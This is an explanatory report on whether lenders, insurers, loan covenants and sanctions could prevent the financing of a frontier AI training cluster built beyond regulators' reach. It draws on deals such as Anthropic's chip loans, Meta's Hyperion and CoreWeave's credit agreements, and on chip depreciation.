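# Can finance, insurance and sanctions stop an AI cluster built outside regulation?

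## What "outside regulation" means, and the argument that nobody would finance such a cluster

A frontier cluster is a set of linked AI chips large enough to train models at or near the current best. It fills one or more very large buildings, needs as much electricity as a city, and costs tens of billions of dollars to build. Much of that money comes from banks, investment funds and insurers, which answer to regulators, so it seems that a builder who wanted to escape rules on AI training could not raise the money.

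Here, a cluster is "outside regulation" if it is built so that no government willing to enforce rules on AI training can inspect or stop it. A site run by an American company in a country with weak rules, for example, does not qualify, because the US government can still give the company orders.

### How large the biggest clusters are, and what they cost

The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite pictures, permits and company statements. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, puts New Carlisle in Indiana first, with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power (the electricity available to the computing hardware). Amazon owns the site and Anthropic uses it. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 follows with about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego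 draws about 800 on average. About one in five of Epoch AI's estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order of the top three is uncertain. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

A data center and a cluster differ slightly. Epoch AI counts neighbouring buildings with a common owner or operator as one data center, whether or not a network links them. A single site can also run many jobs at once. The power figures therefore show how much a builder can put in one place, though one training run may use less.

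The reference cluster is an example with round numbers. It has one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of power and costs $50 billion, of which $35 billion is for computing hardware and $15 billion is for land, buildings, power equipment and cooling.

Published estimates fall on both sides of that figure. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave one on the company's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) and a higher one on its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives an independent estimate. The research firm Bernstein produced two in 2026, one in June, reported in 卜's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, and one in October, reported in 财联社's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026). Bank of America's estimate appears in World Finance's *Is computing power ABS on the horizon to fund AI?*.

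| Estimate | Cost per gigawatt | Computing hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Huang, August 2025 (NVIDIA) | $50–60 billion | about $35 billion (Nvidia's share) |
| Epoch AI, November 2025 | $44 billion | $30 billion |
| Bernstein, June 2026 (卜) | $47.3 billion | $32.3 billion |
| Huang, August 2026 (NVIDIA) | $60 billion | about $40 billion (Nvidia's share) |
| Bernstein, October 2026 (财联社) | $34.6–39.5 billion | – |
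| Bank of America (World Finance) | $50 billion | – |

Part of the spread comes from what people count as a gigawatt. Epoch AI's estimate is $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but about $30 billion per gigawatt for the whole site, including cooling. Bernstein's June estimate is for the whole site, with 78% of the power going to the racks, and would be about $61 billion if counted per gigawatt of server power. The figure also depends on the chip generation. Huang put Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt at $25 billion for its Grace Blackwell systems and $40 billion for the newer Vera Rubin. Fifty billion dollars is a reasonable middle value, and a builder who cannot raise that much will usually be unable to raise $40 billion either.

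The builder needs nearly all of this money before the cluster earns anything. Bernstein's June figures reportedly put electricity for a gigawatt at about $1.3 billion a year, even at a fairly high price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. A hostile government therefore has far less money left to block once the chips are running, so refusing finance does the most harm during construction. At the sites Epoch AI had tracked by late 2025, the time from breaking ground to a gigawatt of site power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years.

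### Which states can claim authority over a data center

Under the territorial principle of international law, a state may exercise jurisdiction over conduct that takes place on its territory or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it may also bind its own citizens and companies when they act abroad. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, used the two principles to estimate how far American authority could stretch. They collected 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 48% of them by investment value. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, places 54% of the world's computing capacity on American soil. Together:

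0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

So the United States could claim some authority over roughly 76% of the world's capacity. The share is about 80% for data centers with a stated AI purpose, since American companies operated 56% of those outside the United States, measured by value.

These numbers are rough. They use investment as a proxy for computing power, 36% of the investment value has no known operator, and Chinese projects are probably undercounted, which would make the American share look too large. But the 54% covers data centers of every kind. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the American share of advanced AI clusters at almost three quarters in May 2025, and starting from that share would give an AI figure near 90%.

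A legal claim is also much weaker than control. Richardson and colleagues point out that several governments may claim the same building, and that the outcome depends on enforcement power, treaties and whether the company cooperates. They also found more than $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator, in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa. Yet every AI project whose chips they could identify used American-designed ones, so a builder can find land and an operator beyond Washington's reach more easily than chips.

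### Lawful, secret and defiant clusters

Builders could get away from AI rules in at least three ways, and a banker would look at each quite differently.

The mildest way to build outside regulation is to build lawfully in a lenient country. OpenAI's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates shows how such a project might look. Epoch AI lists the Emirati company G42 as the site's owner and expects the site to hold the equivalent of about two million Nvidia H100 chips by the start of 2028. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), data centers abroad operate under local law, and the Gulf attracts them with sovereign wealth, cheap energy and permissive siting rules. Stargate UAE is not outside regulation, since Washington has power over OpenAI and the supply of chips. It would be much closer to that if a local tenant and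 a local operator replaced the American ones, but lending to it would still break no law. The lenders' worries would be commercial: whether the tenant pays, whether the chips get their export licence, and whether the site is safe. Safety is a real worry because Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East in March 2026.

A host country needs enough electricity as well as lenient rules. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts 30 gigawatts at about 90% of Britain's generating capacity, so one gigawatt is about 3%. A country with a much smaller grid would have to build a power station as well as the cluster.

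A secret cluster breaks a specific rule and hides the fact. For example, a company could finance an ordinary cloud campus and fill one hall with chips that it was legally required to report but did not. Banks would lend to it on normal terms for as long as the deception held, but it would have difficulty deceiving lenders who read the contracts and inspect the collateral. This is harder at a large site, because Epoch AI finds such sites through their cooling equipment, which is very difficult to conceal, although satellite images of chillers do not show what the chips are computing. Smaller quantities of chips are easier to hide, and Brookings notes that H100 and H200 chips are portable enough to smuggle.

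A defiant builder acts openly, as a government already under sanctions would if it announced a gigawatt cluster and turned inspectors away. Every bank would know from the first day whom it was dealing with, and many would face legal penalties for taking part. The closest thing to a test in Richardson and colleagues' data is Russia, where 36% of data center projects had reported setbacks, the highest rate of any country, compared with 12% across the whole set. But the causes ranged from scarce resources to regulation, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of sanctions.

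### Unfinanceable, or only dearer, slower or smaller

A project is unfinanceable if its builder cannot raise the money at any price. Most steps lenders take against a project they dislike do not make it unfinanceable.

Lenders may charge more. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes $34.5 billion of debt that pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips for Anthropic to lease. The largest part, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest. Its lenders get their money back first, and the chipmaker Broadcom has promised to cover part of any loss. Another $4.5 billion has neither protection and pays 8.5%. Paying that extra 2.75 percentage points on all $35 billion of the reference cluster's hardware would cost its builder about $960 million a year, just under 2% of the cluster's price. Lenders to a builder outside regulation would surely want more than that, but how much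 more is unknown because no such loan has a published price.

Refusals can also delay a cluster. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt American data center and found that each year of delay destroys about $550 million of value, some 5.5% of the total. At the same rate, the reference cluster would lose about $5.5 billion for each year of delay. A builder who wants to train the best models could also fall behind the frontier, even after raising all the money. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace holds, a cluster designed to match the record but finished a year late would have less than a third of the new record's computing power.

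The builder could also raise less money and build a smaller cluster. A tenth of the reference cluster's budget, $5 billion, buys roughly 100 megawatts, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues call large but no longer enough for frontier training. For a government that cares only about frontier clusters, a smaller cluster may be nearly as good an outcome as an outright refusal of financing.

### The argument in five premises

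In its full form, the argument that nobody would finance a cluster outside regulation runs as follows:

1. The cluster costs more than its builder owns.
2. Outside money on that scale comes from regulated institutions.
3. Those institutions refuse when the law or their own risk rules require it.
4. Governments, banks and insurers can deny payment services and insurance even to a builder who has the money.
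5. No substitute for these institutions is large enough.

Premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 together imply that a builder cannot find the money. Premise 4 covers builders who can pay without lenders or outside investors. They still have to send billions of dollars to suppliers and may need insurance for the shipments. If premise 4 fails, the argument applies only to builders who need outside money.

Several big technology companies could buy a reference cluster without a loan, which seems to weaken the cost premise. According to World Finance, Sung Cho of Goldman Sachs claimed in December 2025 that big technology companies had paid for 90% of AI investment to date out of their operating cash flows, though borrowing has grown since then. But these are also the companies regulators can reach most easily, through their offices, staff and stock market listings. Their wealth matters to the argument only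 if one of them, or a state with similar means, wanted to operate outside regulation.

Recent deals support the premise about regulated institutions. Funds run by the investment firm Apollo led the $34.5 billion of lending for Anthropic's chips, alongside Blackstone and global banks. Gombar reports in *Bank of America's 'Robust' AI Data Center Deal Pipeline* that the bank helped arrange $14 billion of debt for a gigawatt-scale site in Michigan. Sources disagree about whether such money is scarce. World Finance describes finance as the coming constraint on AI construction, while Epoch AI concludes from Anthropic's loans that it is unlikely to be one in the near term. Epoch AI has the better evidence because it works from completed deals. But those lenders relied on a well-known tenant and on promises from Broadcom and Google, and a builder outside regulation would probably have neither.

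The claim that no substitute is large enough is the hardest to settle in general, because funders such as a treasury, a sovereign wealth fund and the holder of a cryptocurrency fortune have different limits.

### The law as it stands, and the checks people have proposed

No sanctions programme now targets AI clusters for being unregulated. Part of the argument therefore concerns law that somebody would first have to write.

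None of the existing rules on sanctions, export controls or money laundering depends on whether a cluster obeys rules about training AI. Sanctions forbid dealings with people, companies or countries that a government has targeted. Export controls require a licence before anyone ships or transfers particular goods, including advanced AI chips. Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules require banks to identify their customers and those customers' owners, monitor payments and report suspicious ones.

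The gap matters most for the lawful cluster in a lenient country. A cautious bank may decline to lend to it, but nothing requires the bank to refuse, and a competitor may be willing to lend. A secret cluster often breaks a law already in force, such as an export control, and its owner has probably misled the lenders as well. For a defiant builder, much depends on whether the host country is already under sanctions for some other reason.

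A few researchers have proposed using finance to monitor computing power. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) contains the most direct proposal, in which governments would require financial institutions to flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, monitor payments to chipmakers and compare the records with customs data. It cites as a precedent a bank's report of suspicious activity in the early 2010s, which led investigators to an international bribery scheme. It also lists shell companies among the ways to evade such checks. The proposal is more modest than the five premises require, because banks would only raise an alarm and a government would have to stop the project.

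Other proposals put the duty on whoever runs the data center. Richardson and colleagues build on a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and colleagues, who suggested that operators keep records, verify what AI companies say about their use of computing power, and enforce regulations. An operator sees far more of what happens on the chips than a lender does. But these checks fail if the builder runs the cluster itself in a country that does not require them.

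Measures aimed at large sites may become less effective as developers learn to train models across many smaller ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that developers are having growing success with this, which makes inspections for hidden sites less effective. It says whistleblower programmes and records of who holds each chip would probably hold up better. Banks would have the same difficulty as inspectors. A $50 billion loan is conspicuous, but a $5 billion loan for a 100-megawatt site looks like ordinary business, and ten such sites have the power of the reference cluster.

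## How borrowed money pays for a frontier cluster

In the largest recent deals, lenders lend to a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company set up to hold one project's assets, contracts and debts. The SPV uses the loan to buy chips or put up a building, which it rents to a tenant under a long contract. The rent pays the interest and gradually repays the loan. If the tenant stops paying rent, the lenders can seize and sell the chips or the building.

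Project finance is lending that is repaid from one project's income and secured on its assets. A GPU-backed loan is project finance secured on AI chips and the contracts to rent them out. An asset-backed security is a bond repaid from assets such as leases, and its issuer usually divides it into tranches that take losses in a fixed order. A cautious insurer and a bolder fund can then lend against the same chips at different rates. Much of this money is private credit, meaning loans from investment funds and insurers instead of banks.

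### The loan for Anthropic's chips

Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue in November 2025, when it announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI later traced nearly $50 billion of debt financing that buildout. The largest part, $34.5 billion, pays for Google's AI chips (TPUs), which Broadcom helps to make.

Anthropic leases these chips for five years from an SPV called AI XPV Platform, which borrows the money and buys the racks. The Paypers reports that Apollo's Atlas SP Partners formed the SPV. The lenders pay in about 16 stages of roughly $2.2 billion as the racks arrive, which keeps the debt in line with the equipment they could seize. If they discovered a legal problem halfway through, they could stop paying, and the builder would be left with half a cluster.

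The debt has three tranches:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest | Order of repayment | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | before B | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | before B | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | after A1 and A2 | no |

A backstop is a stronger company's promise to cover part of the lenders' loss. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds go to the lenders, and Broadcom pays whatever the A1 and A2 lenders are still owed. Broadcom's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to American regulators, puts its maximum exposure at $29 billion. The exposure grows as racks arrive and shrinks as the customer pays. Broadcom held only $19.6 billion in cash in early May 2026, but its operations had brought in $10.5 billion in the previous three months, so lenders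 had good reason to believe the promise.

Broadcom's backstop is worth at most 2.75 percentage points to the A2 lenders, the gap between 5.75% and 8.5%. That is $660 million a year on $24 billion. Even without Broadcom, the A2 lenders would presumably accept less than 8.5% because they would be repaid before the B lenders, so the backstop probably accounts for only part of the gap.

That calculation assumes the A2 lenders would have lent without Broadcom's support at some interest rate, but they may not have. The deal shows that investors would put $4.5 billion into Anthropic's unsupported debt, but not that they would put in $34.5 billion. For a builder outside regulation, how much it can borrow without a backstop matters more than the interest rate.

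Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone have since agreed to provide a much larger sum for Anthropic, $63 billion for more Broadcom chips and networking gear, according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*. *Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return* (Chang, 2026) describes what is probably the same package as $60 billion for about 1.5 gigawatts. Anthropic was offering Blackstone a total return above 10% to take part, as financing costs rose. A total return is not an interest rate, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 8.5% on tranche B, but Anthropic was paying a lot for some of its financing despite its famous backers.

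### The loans for the buildings

Anthropic also needs data centers to house the chips. Epoch AI found that project companies at five sites have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. That is $10.6 billion per gigawatt, or about 70% of the reference cluster's $15 billion cost for everything except computing hardware. Three of the developers (TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8) started out as bitcoin miners.

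The chain of payments is longer here. Anthropic pays Fluidstack, a cloud company. Fluidstack rents the buildings from the project companies, which repay the lenders. Google has promised to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. At Lake Mariner, a TeraWulf site with $3.2 billion of debt, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return for its promise, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

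Google's backstop at Lake Mariner takes effect for each building only when that building's lease begins. Until then, the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the work. The debt pays 7.75%, which Epoch AI attributes partly to the risk of construction delays and partly to the limits on Google's support. There is no similar tranche without the backstop, so nobody can calculate how much it saved.

### Meta's Hyperion and a loan to a neocloud

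Meta has far more money than Anthropic had in 2025, and it still used an SPV for Hyperion, its data center campus in Louisiana. Funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20% (Fortune, 2025). Meta rents the campus from the venture and operates it. Funds and accounts managed by the bond investor PIMCO provided most of the $27.3 billion of debt, according to Clifford Chance (2025), the law firm that advised them. BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the debt.

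This money covers buildings, power, cooling and network connections. Meta has given the investors a residual value guarantee, which protects them if the campus is worth less than expected when Meta leaves (Kirkland & Ellis, *Kirkland Represents Blue Owl on Joint Venture with Meta*, 2025). The guarantee matters because Meta can leave fairly early. According to *Study*, findvalue23's commentary on the deal, the lease runs for five four-year periods from June 2029, and Meta must also pay any construction costs above 105% of the budget.

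According to Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Seal $30 Billion Private Capital Deal for AI* (2025), the SPV's owners put in about $2.5 billion and the SPV borrowed more than $27 billion, so the owners supplied around 8% of the total. At that ratio, the reference cluster's owners would supply about $4.2 billion of its $50 billion cost. A builder whom no lender trusts would have to supply all of it.

CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud (a company that buys AI chips and rents out their computing power), borrows against its customer contracts. Its $3.1 billion loan of May 2026 finances work under two of these contracts (CoreWeave, 2026), and the rating agencies Moody's and Fitch rated the loan below investment grade. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) sets the interest at 4.5 percentage points above SFOR, a benchmark rate for overnight dollar loans. It also requires the borrower, a special-purpose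 vehicle (SPV), to keep its income at least 1.35 times its debt payments once the period for drawing money ends.

The complete cancellation of a customer contract is a default on CoreWeave's loan. If a court suspends a contract, CoreWeave has 90 days to find a comparable replacement. A government that could not act against the cluster directly might therefore still trigger a default by acting against the customer.

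Some loans depend less on signed contracts. In August 2026 CoreWeave borrowed another $2.6 billion for about five years against contracts that last three years on average (CoreWeave 2026). The lenders are betting that somebody will want the chips in years four and five, even though AI chips lose value quickly.

### How the law gets into a loan

Banks and funds write legal requirements into the loan and check that borrowers meet them before releasing money. The May 2026 CoreWeave agreement has more than 120 pages of terms, and several would create problems for a cluster built outside regulation.

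Before the loan took effect, CoreWeave had to provide the identity documents that anti-money-laundering rules require. Where the rules call for it, each lender also had to receive a certificate naming the people who ultimately own the SPV.

CoreWeave also agreed to comply with sanctions law. Neither the SPV nor its directors may be under sanctions, and the SPV may not use the loan in a way that would cause a lender to violate them. The agreement covers American, Canadian, British, EU and United Nations sanctions, and it treats any company at least half owned by sanctioned parties as sanctioned too. It lists only Cuba, Iran, North Korea and the Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine as sanctioned territories. Russia and China are not on the list, so a borrower there would fail the test only if it were sanctioned itself or sanctioned parties owned at least half of it.

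The loan terms are looser on licences. CoreWeave states that it has the government approvals it needs, except where a gap would not seriously harm the business, and it must be able to repeat that statement each time it draws money. The wording is broad enough to include an export licence for chips, and the need for that licence has already stalled loans in Asia.

Insurance is a drawdown condition, meaning that the borrower must prove it is in place before the lender releases money. At each draw, CoreWeave must show that its policies are in force and that the lenders' agent has first claim on any payout for the equipment. An insurer that withdrew cover could therefore unintentionally stop the next loan payment, even if every lender was willing to continue.

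The lenders also learn a lot about the hardware. They receive a construction report every month and the serial numbers of the racks within 60 days of each draw, and their agent may visit the sites. A builder hiding a hall of unreported chips would have to keep deceiving the lenders through all of these checks. But the lenders are checking that their collateral exists and earns money, and they would not learn what the chips are computing.

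Spending the loan in breach of sanctions is an immediate default, while the borrower has 30 days to fix most other breaches. After a default, lenders holding more than half of the debt can cancel the undrawn money, demand repayment of the rest and seize the collateral. They can also choose to do nothing, and they can waive the drawdown conditions. Because the contract leaves these choices to the lenders, only a law that binds the lenders themselves can force them to withdraw.

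In such a loan, CoreWeave promises to obey all laws that apply to it or its property, including laws passed later. If Congress passed a law on AI training, a serious breach could therefore become a default under existing loans, even if they have no clause specific to AI.

### Whom the lenders answer to

The four main kinds of lender have different supervisors. In the United States they are:

| Lender | Supervisor | What it must check |
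|---|---|---|
| Bank | the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation | the borrower's identity and owners, sanctions lists, suspicious payments, the risk of loss |
| Insurer | state insurance departments, which coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) | sanctions lists, and whether it holds enough capital for the risk |
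| Pension fund | the Department of Labor for most private employers' plans; state law for public ones | sanctions lists, whether the investment is prudent, conflicts of interest |
| Private credit fund | the Securities and Exchange Commission, through the fund's manager | sanctions lists, and its duties to its own investors |

Sanctions appear in every row because they bind all American people and companies, not only banks. The duty to identify a borrower and its owners falls mainly on banks. Insurers also have anti-money-laundering duties, but these mostly cover the policies they sell.

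CoreWeave's agreement reflects the rules of several of these supervisors. It allows ratings only from agencies that the NAIC has approved, which matters to insurers because a rating affects how much capital they must hold. Each lender must also confirm that it is not using money from pension plans covered by federal law, or that an exemption applies. The loan's arrangers include Japanese, French, German and Canadian banks, which have supervisors both at home and in the United States.

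An insurance commissioner would care about a borrower's dispute with AI regulators only if it made the loan less likely to be repaid.

### Would an offshore SPV help?

CoreWeave's SPV is registered in Delaware. A builder could instead register its SPV in an offshore centre such as the Cayman Islands. That might change the SPV's taxes and which courts would handle its bankruptcy, but it would not change the rules that apply to an American or German bank that lends to it.

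Under the loan terms, the lenders must also identify the SPV's direct and indirect owners, wherever it is registered, and the sanctions test covers owners behind any number of intermediate companies. A Delaware company that belonged to a sanctioned government would fail these tests, even though a Cayman company with an acceptable owner could pass.

An offshore address would help a builder only if its lenders were also beyond the reach of the governments concerned, and a builder with such lenders would have little need for one. Those lenders would still want to know where the chips were, because the location affects whether they could seize them after a default. CoreWeave's lenders register their claims under American and Canadian law and can enforce them in court there. A lender to a defiant builder would have to ask the host government to hand over $35 billion of chips that the government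 presumably wants to keep. The lender would probably treat the loan as unsecured and lend much less.

### Is private credit a way around the banks?

Private credit is an objection to the claim that outside money comes from regulated institutions. Private credit funds take no deposits, so bank supervisors don't examine their loans. In 2024 the US Treasury adopted a rule giving many investment advisers anti-money-laundering duties from 2026, but in 2025 it announced a delay until 2028. On paper, a fund manager has more freedom than a bank to lend to an unusual borrower.

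In practice, private lenders require similar paperwork. Blackstone and the investment firm Magnetar led an earlier loan to CoreWeave, signed in 2024. CoreWeave's *Fifth Amendment to Credit Agreement* (2025) changed the loan's terms and again required identity documents and a certificate of ownership before the changes took effect. U.S. Bank held the project's accounts and had its own legal duty to know whose money it was handling. Its trust company acted as agent for the lenders.

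Much of the money behind private credit is also regulated. Blackstone invested in the Anthropic deal through its credit and insurance business. Apollo owns Athene, which sells retirement savings products, although Apollo's announcement (2026) does not name Athene as a lender. Global banks took part too, according to Paul, Weiss' *Apollo Leads $35 Billion Capital Solution for Broadcom AI XPV Platform* (2026). Blackstone was the anchor investor in CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan of March 2026, but two banks, MUFG and Morgan Stanley, organised it (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

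This reply is strong where sanctions apply. An American fund that knowingly financed a sanctioned builder would break the law, as a bank would, and its banks and investors would have their own reasons to stop it. The reply is much weaker for a lawful cluster in a lenient country. If a bank declined to finance one, a fund that specialises in difficult loans might still lend at 12% or 15%. The evidence also comes entirely from American borrowers and mostly from American lenders, so we can infer little from it about a fund in a country that ignores Western sanctions. Such a fund would have to be enormous, since $50 billion is about 5% of everything Apollo manages.

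A missing backstop may be harder to get around than a reluctant lender. Broadcom and Google made their promises because they benefit when Anthropic deploys more TPUs. The supplier of a cluster outside regulation would have the same commercial motive, but if the chips were American-designed, the US government could forbid it to sell them.

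## How fast chips lose value and what replacing them costs

A lender to a frontier cluster wants to be repaid before the chips become worthless, and the builder needs new chips once the old ones can no longer do the job. Both deadlines depend on how long an AI chip lasts, which people measure in three ways.

A chip's physical life ends when it breaks. Its accounting life is the number of years over which the owner spreads the purchase cost as a yearly expense, called depreciation. For the reference cluster's $35 billion of hardware, that expense would be $5.8 billion a year over six years or $11.7 billion a year over three, although the owner pays the same cash either way. A chip's economic life ends, according to Fortune (2026), when its revenue no longer covers the purchase cost, the running costs and the cost of capital. An owner who has already paid for a chip will often run it for longer,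 because any rent above the cost of power and space is still worth having.

AI chips rarely wear out before their owners want to replace them. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) notes that Google Cloud shut down its last Nvidia P100 chips nine years after their launch and Microsoft retired its V100s after eight, though the chips still worked. At one American academic computing centre, staff replaced 0.36% of A100 chips and 0.82% of H100s a year. *Lifespan of AI Chips* (Kshirsagar) cites an estimate that chips last one to three years, which came from an unnamed Google architect. The H100 figure is better evidence than that estimate, although it covers only 608 chips over 146 days.

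Chips stop being useful for frontier training much sooner. Epoch AI measured the time from release to last known use in training one of the ten largest models of the day for five chip designs, starting with the V100. The median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5. A single cluster has less time, because its owner usually buys the chips after their release and later developers may train on many more of the same chips. If the largest data center's computing power keeps doubling every seven months, a cluster that matched the record would have less than a tenth of the new record two years later.

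### What the cloud companies assume

American accounting rules let each company estimate the useful life of its equipment, and the estimate may differ from both the physical and the economic life (Usvyatsky, 2025, *Depreciation of GPUs*). *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) collects the estimates from the companies' latest annual reports. Hudson Labs, an investment research company, and analysts at theCUBE Research reported the earlier changes at Microsoft and Alphabet.

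| Company | Assumed life of servers | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | six years, but five for some | shortened some from six to five in January 2025 |
| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | lengthened most to 5.5 in January 2025 |
| Alphabet | generally six years | lengthened from four to six in 2023 |
| Microsoft | two to six years | lengthened from four to six in July 2022 |
| CoreWeave | six years | lengthened from five to six in January 2023 |

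On the same day, Amazon shortened its estimate of how long its servers last and Meta lengthened its own. Amazon cited the faster pace of technology, especially AI. The change cut Amazon's 2025 net income by $1.0 billion, while Meta's change raised its net income by $2.59 billion. According to Behind the Balance Sheet, Amazon had also retired some equipment early, which cost it about $920 million in the last quarter of 2024. None of the companies reports AI chips separately from other servers, so the table gives only a rough idea of how long they expect the chips to last.

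Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, argues that these useful lives are far too long. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every 12 to 18 months, and Burry puts a chip's real economic life at two or three years. If he is right, the big technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The National Law Review reports Nvidia's reply that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because that is how long they find them useful. Burry has called the practice a common kind of fraud, but that accusation goes too far. Usvyatsky points out that auditors must approve such estimates and that companies may revise them as evidence comes in, though she also expects companies using six years to follow Amazon.

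### What old chips rent and sell for

H100 rents fell until late 2025, which seemed to support Burry's warning, but then they rose. Zeoli puts the rent at more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts the price on a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025. Then demand for AI services jumped, and by March 2026 the price was $2.35. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. In November 2026 the head of Silicon Data, which tracks rents, was still reporting increases for certain older chips (Duprey, 2026, *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*).

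Resale prices have also stayed high. Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* reported in July 2026 that the H100 had kept nearly 80% of its original value and that the A100, a six-year-old design, had kept most of its value.

Chip rents were probably well above running costs even in December 2025, when Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argued that they barely covered those costs. The paper gave the A100's rent as $1.35 an hour, and Zeoli estimates that running one costs about $0.40. Its warning about resale is more convincing. A buyer of used chips needs a building, power and cooling, so the likely buyers are mostly the same companies that will be selling. Those companies will also have far more chips to sell, since Nvidia's data center revenue reached $89 billion in a single quarter of 2026.

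Today's prices also reflect a shortage. Nvidia expects supply to stay tight until at least early 2028, but Duprey notes that Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips could ease the shortage and weaken demand for older ones. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, warns that the market for used AI chips is thin and that prices taken at a single moment can overstate or understate the chips' value.

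An owner's return depends heavily on when the chip was bought. In Zeoli's example, an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, earned about $50,000 after running costs in its first two years. Rented at $2.35 an hour with the same 70% use, it would take about 3.3 years to earn back its price, or five years at $1.70 an hour.

### The yearly payment

The payment on a loan that the borrower repays in equal yearly amounts is

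A = P·r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where A is the yearly payment, P is the sum borrowed, r is the yearly interest rate and n is the number of years. For $35 billion at 5.75% over five years, the top of the fraction is $2.01 billion and the bottom is 0.244, which gives about $8.3 billion a year.

The largest group of lenders on the Anthropic chip loan gets 5.75% interest, with Broadcom's promise backing it. The 15% rate below illustrates what a distrusted builder might pay.

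| Interest rate | Years to repay | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|
| 5.75% | 5 | $8.3 billion |
| 15% | 5 | $10.4 billion |
| 5.75% | 3 | $13.0 billion |
| 15% | 3 | $15.3 billion |

A short hardware life can cost a builder more than a heavy risk premium. Raising the interest rate from 5.75% to 15% adds $2.2 billion a year, while cutting the repayment period from five years to three adds $4.8 billion a year. The five-year loan would need an interest rate of about 25% to cost as much each year as the three-year loan at 5.75%.

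This comparison assumes that the builder replaces the chips as soon as it has repaid the loan, and that the old chips are worthless by then. A builder that kept using them after three years would save money with the shorter loan, because it would pay less interest in total. If the builder could instead sell three-year-old chips for $8.2 billion, about 24% of what they cost, the three-year option at 5.75% would cost no more per year than the five-year option at 15%. At 2026 resale prices, it would cost much less.

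### How lenders treat the value of used chips

Residual value is what hardware can still be sold or rented for when a loan or lease ends. Re-leasing risk is the danger that the first tenant leaves and nobody else will pay enough rent to cover the debt.

If the reference cluster's tenant stops paying two years into the five-year loan at 5.75%, the borrower still owes $22.2 billion, so the lenders need to recover 63% of the hardware's original price. They would get all their money back if used chips sold for 80% of their original price. At 30%, they would lose $11.7 billion, plus the cost of seizing and selling the chips.

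Lenders can protect themselves by lending less, charging more or demanding faster repayment. If they trust the chips' residual value, they can instead let the borrower repay part of the debt at the end of the loan. Deferring $7 billion, or 20% of the price, to the end of the fifth year would cut the yearly payment at 5.75% interest from $8.3 billion to $7.0 billion. The lenders would then depend on the borrower selling the chips for at least $7 billion or finding the money elsewhere.

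Most lenders try not to depend on the chips' value. Zeoli reports that borrowers usually repay GPU-backed loans over three to five years, within the term of the customer's contract, and SemiAnalysis finds that matching the loan to the contract removes most of the risk from changing rents. *AI Credit*, by the rating agency KBRA, similarly gives more weight to the reliability of the income than to the hardware. Clifford Chance's *GPU infrastructure* (2026) describes a claim on the chips themselves as perhaps more of a "belt and braces" protection.

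*Keep the “Infra” in AI Infra* (2026), by another law firm, Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, suggests asking whether a customer will still pay for the capacity in the years after the contract ends. That depends partly on whether the chips suit other work, what it costs to reconfigure them, and whether there is a site with power.

A cluster built outside regulation would be poor collateral. If sanctions or export rules barred lenders from selling the chips to most buyers, a high market price would help them little. They could try to rent out the cluster where it stands, but only to a tenant willing to use a site that the tenant's own government may be trying to close. A cautious lender would therefore value the cluster at close to nothing and lend only against the tenant's contract or the owner's other wealth.

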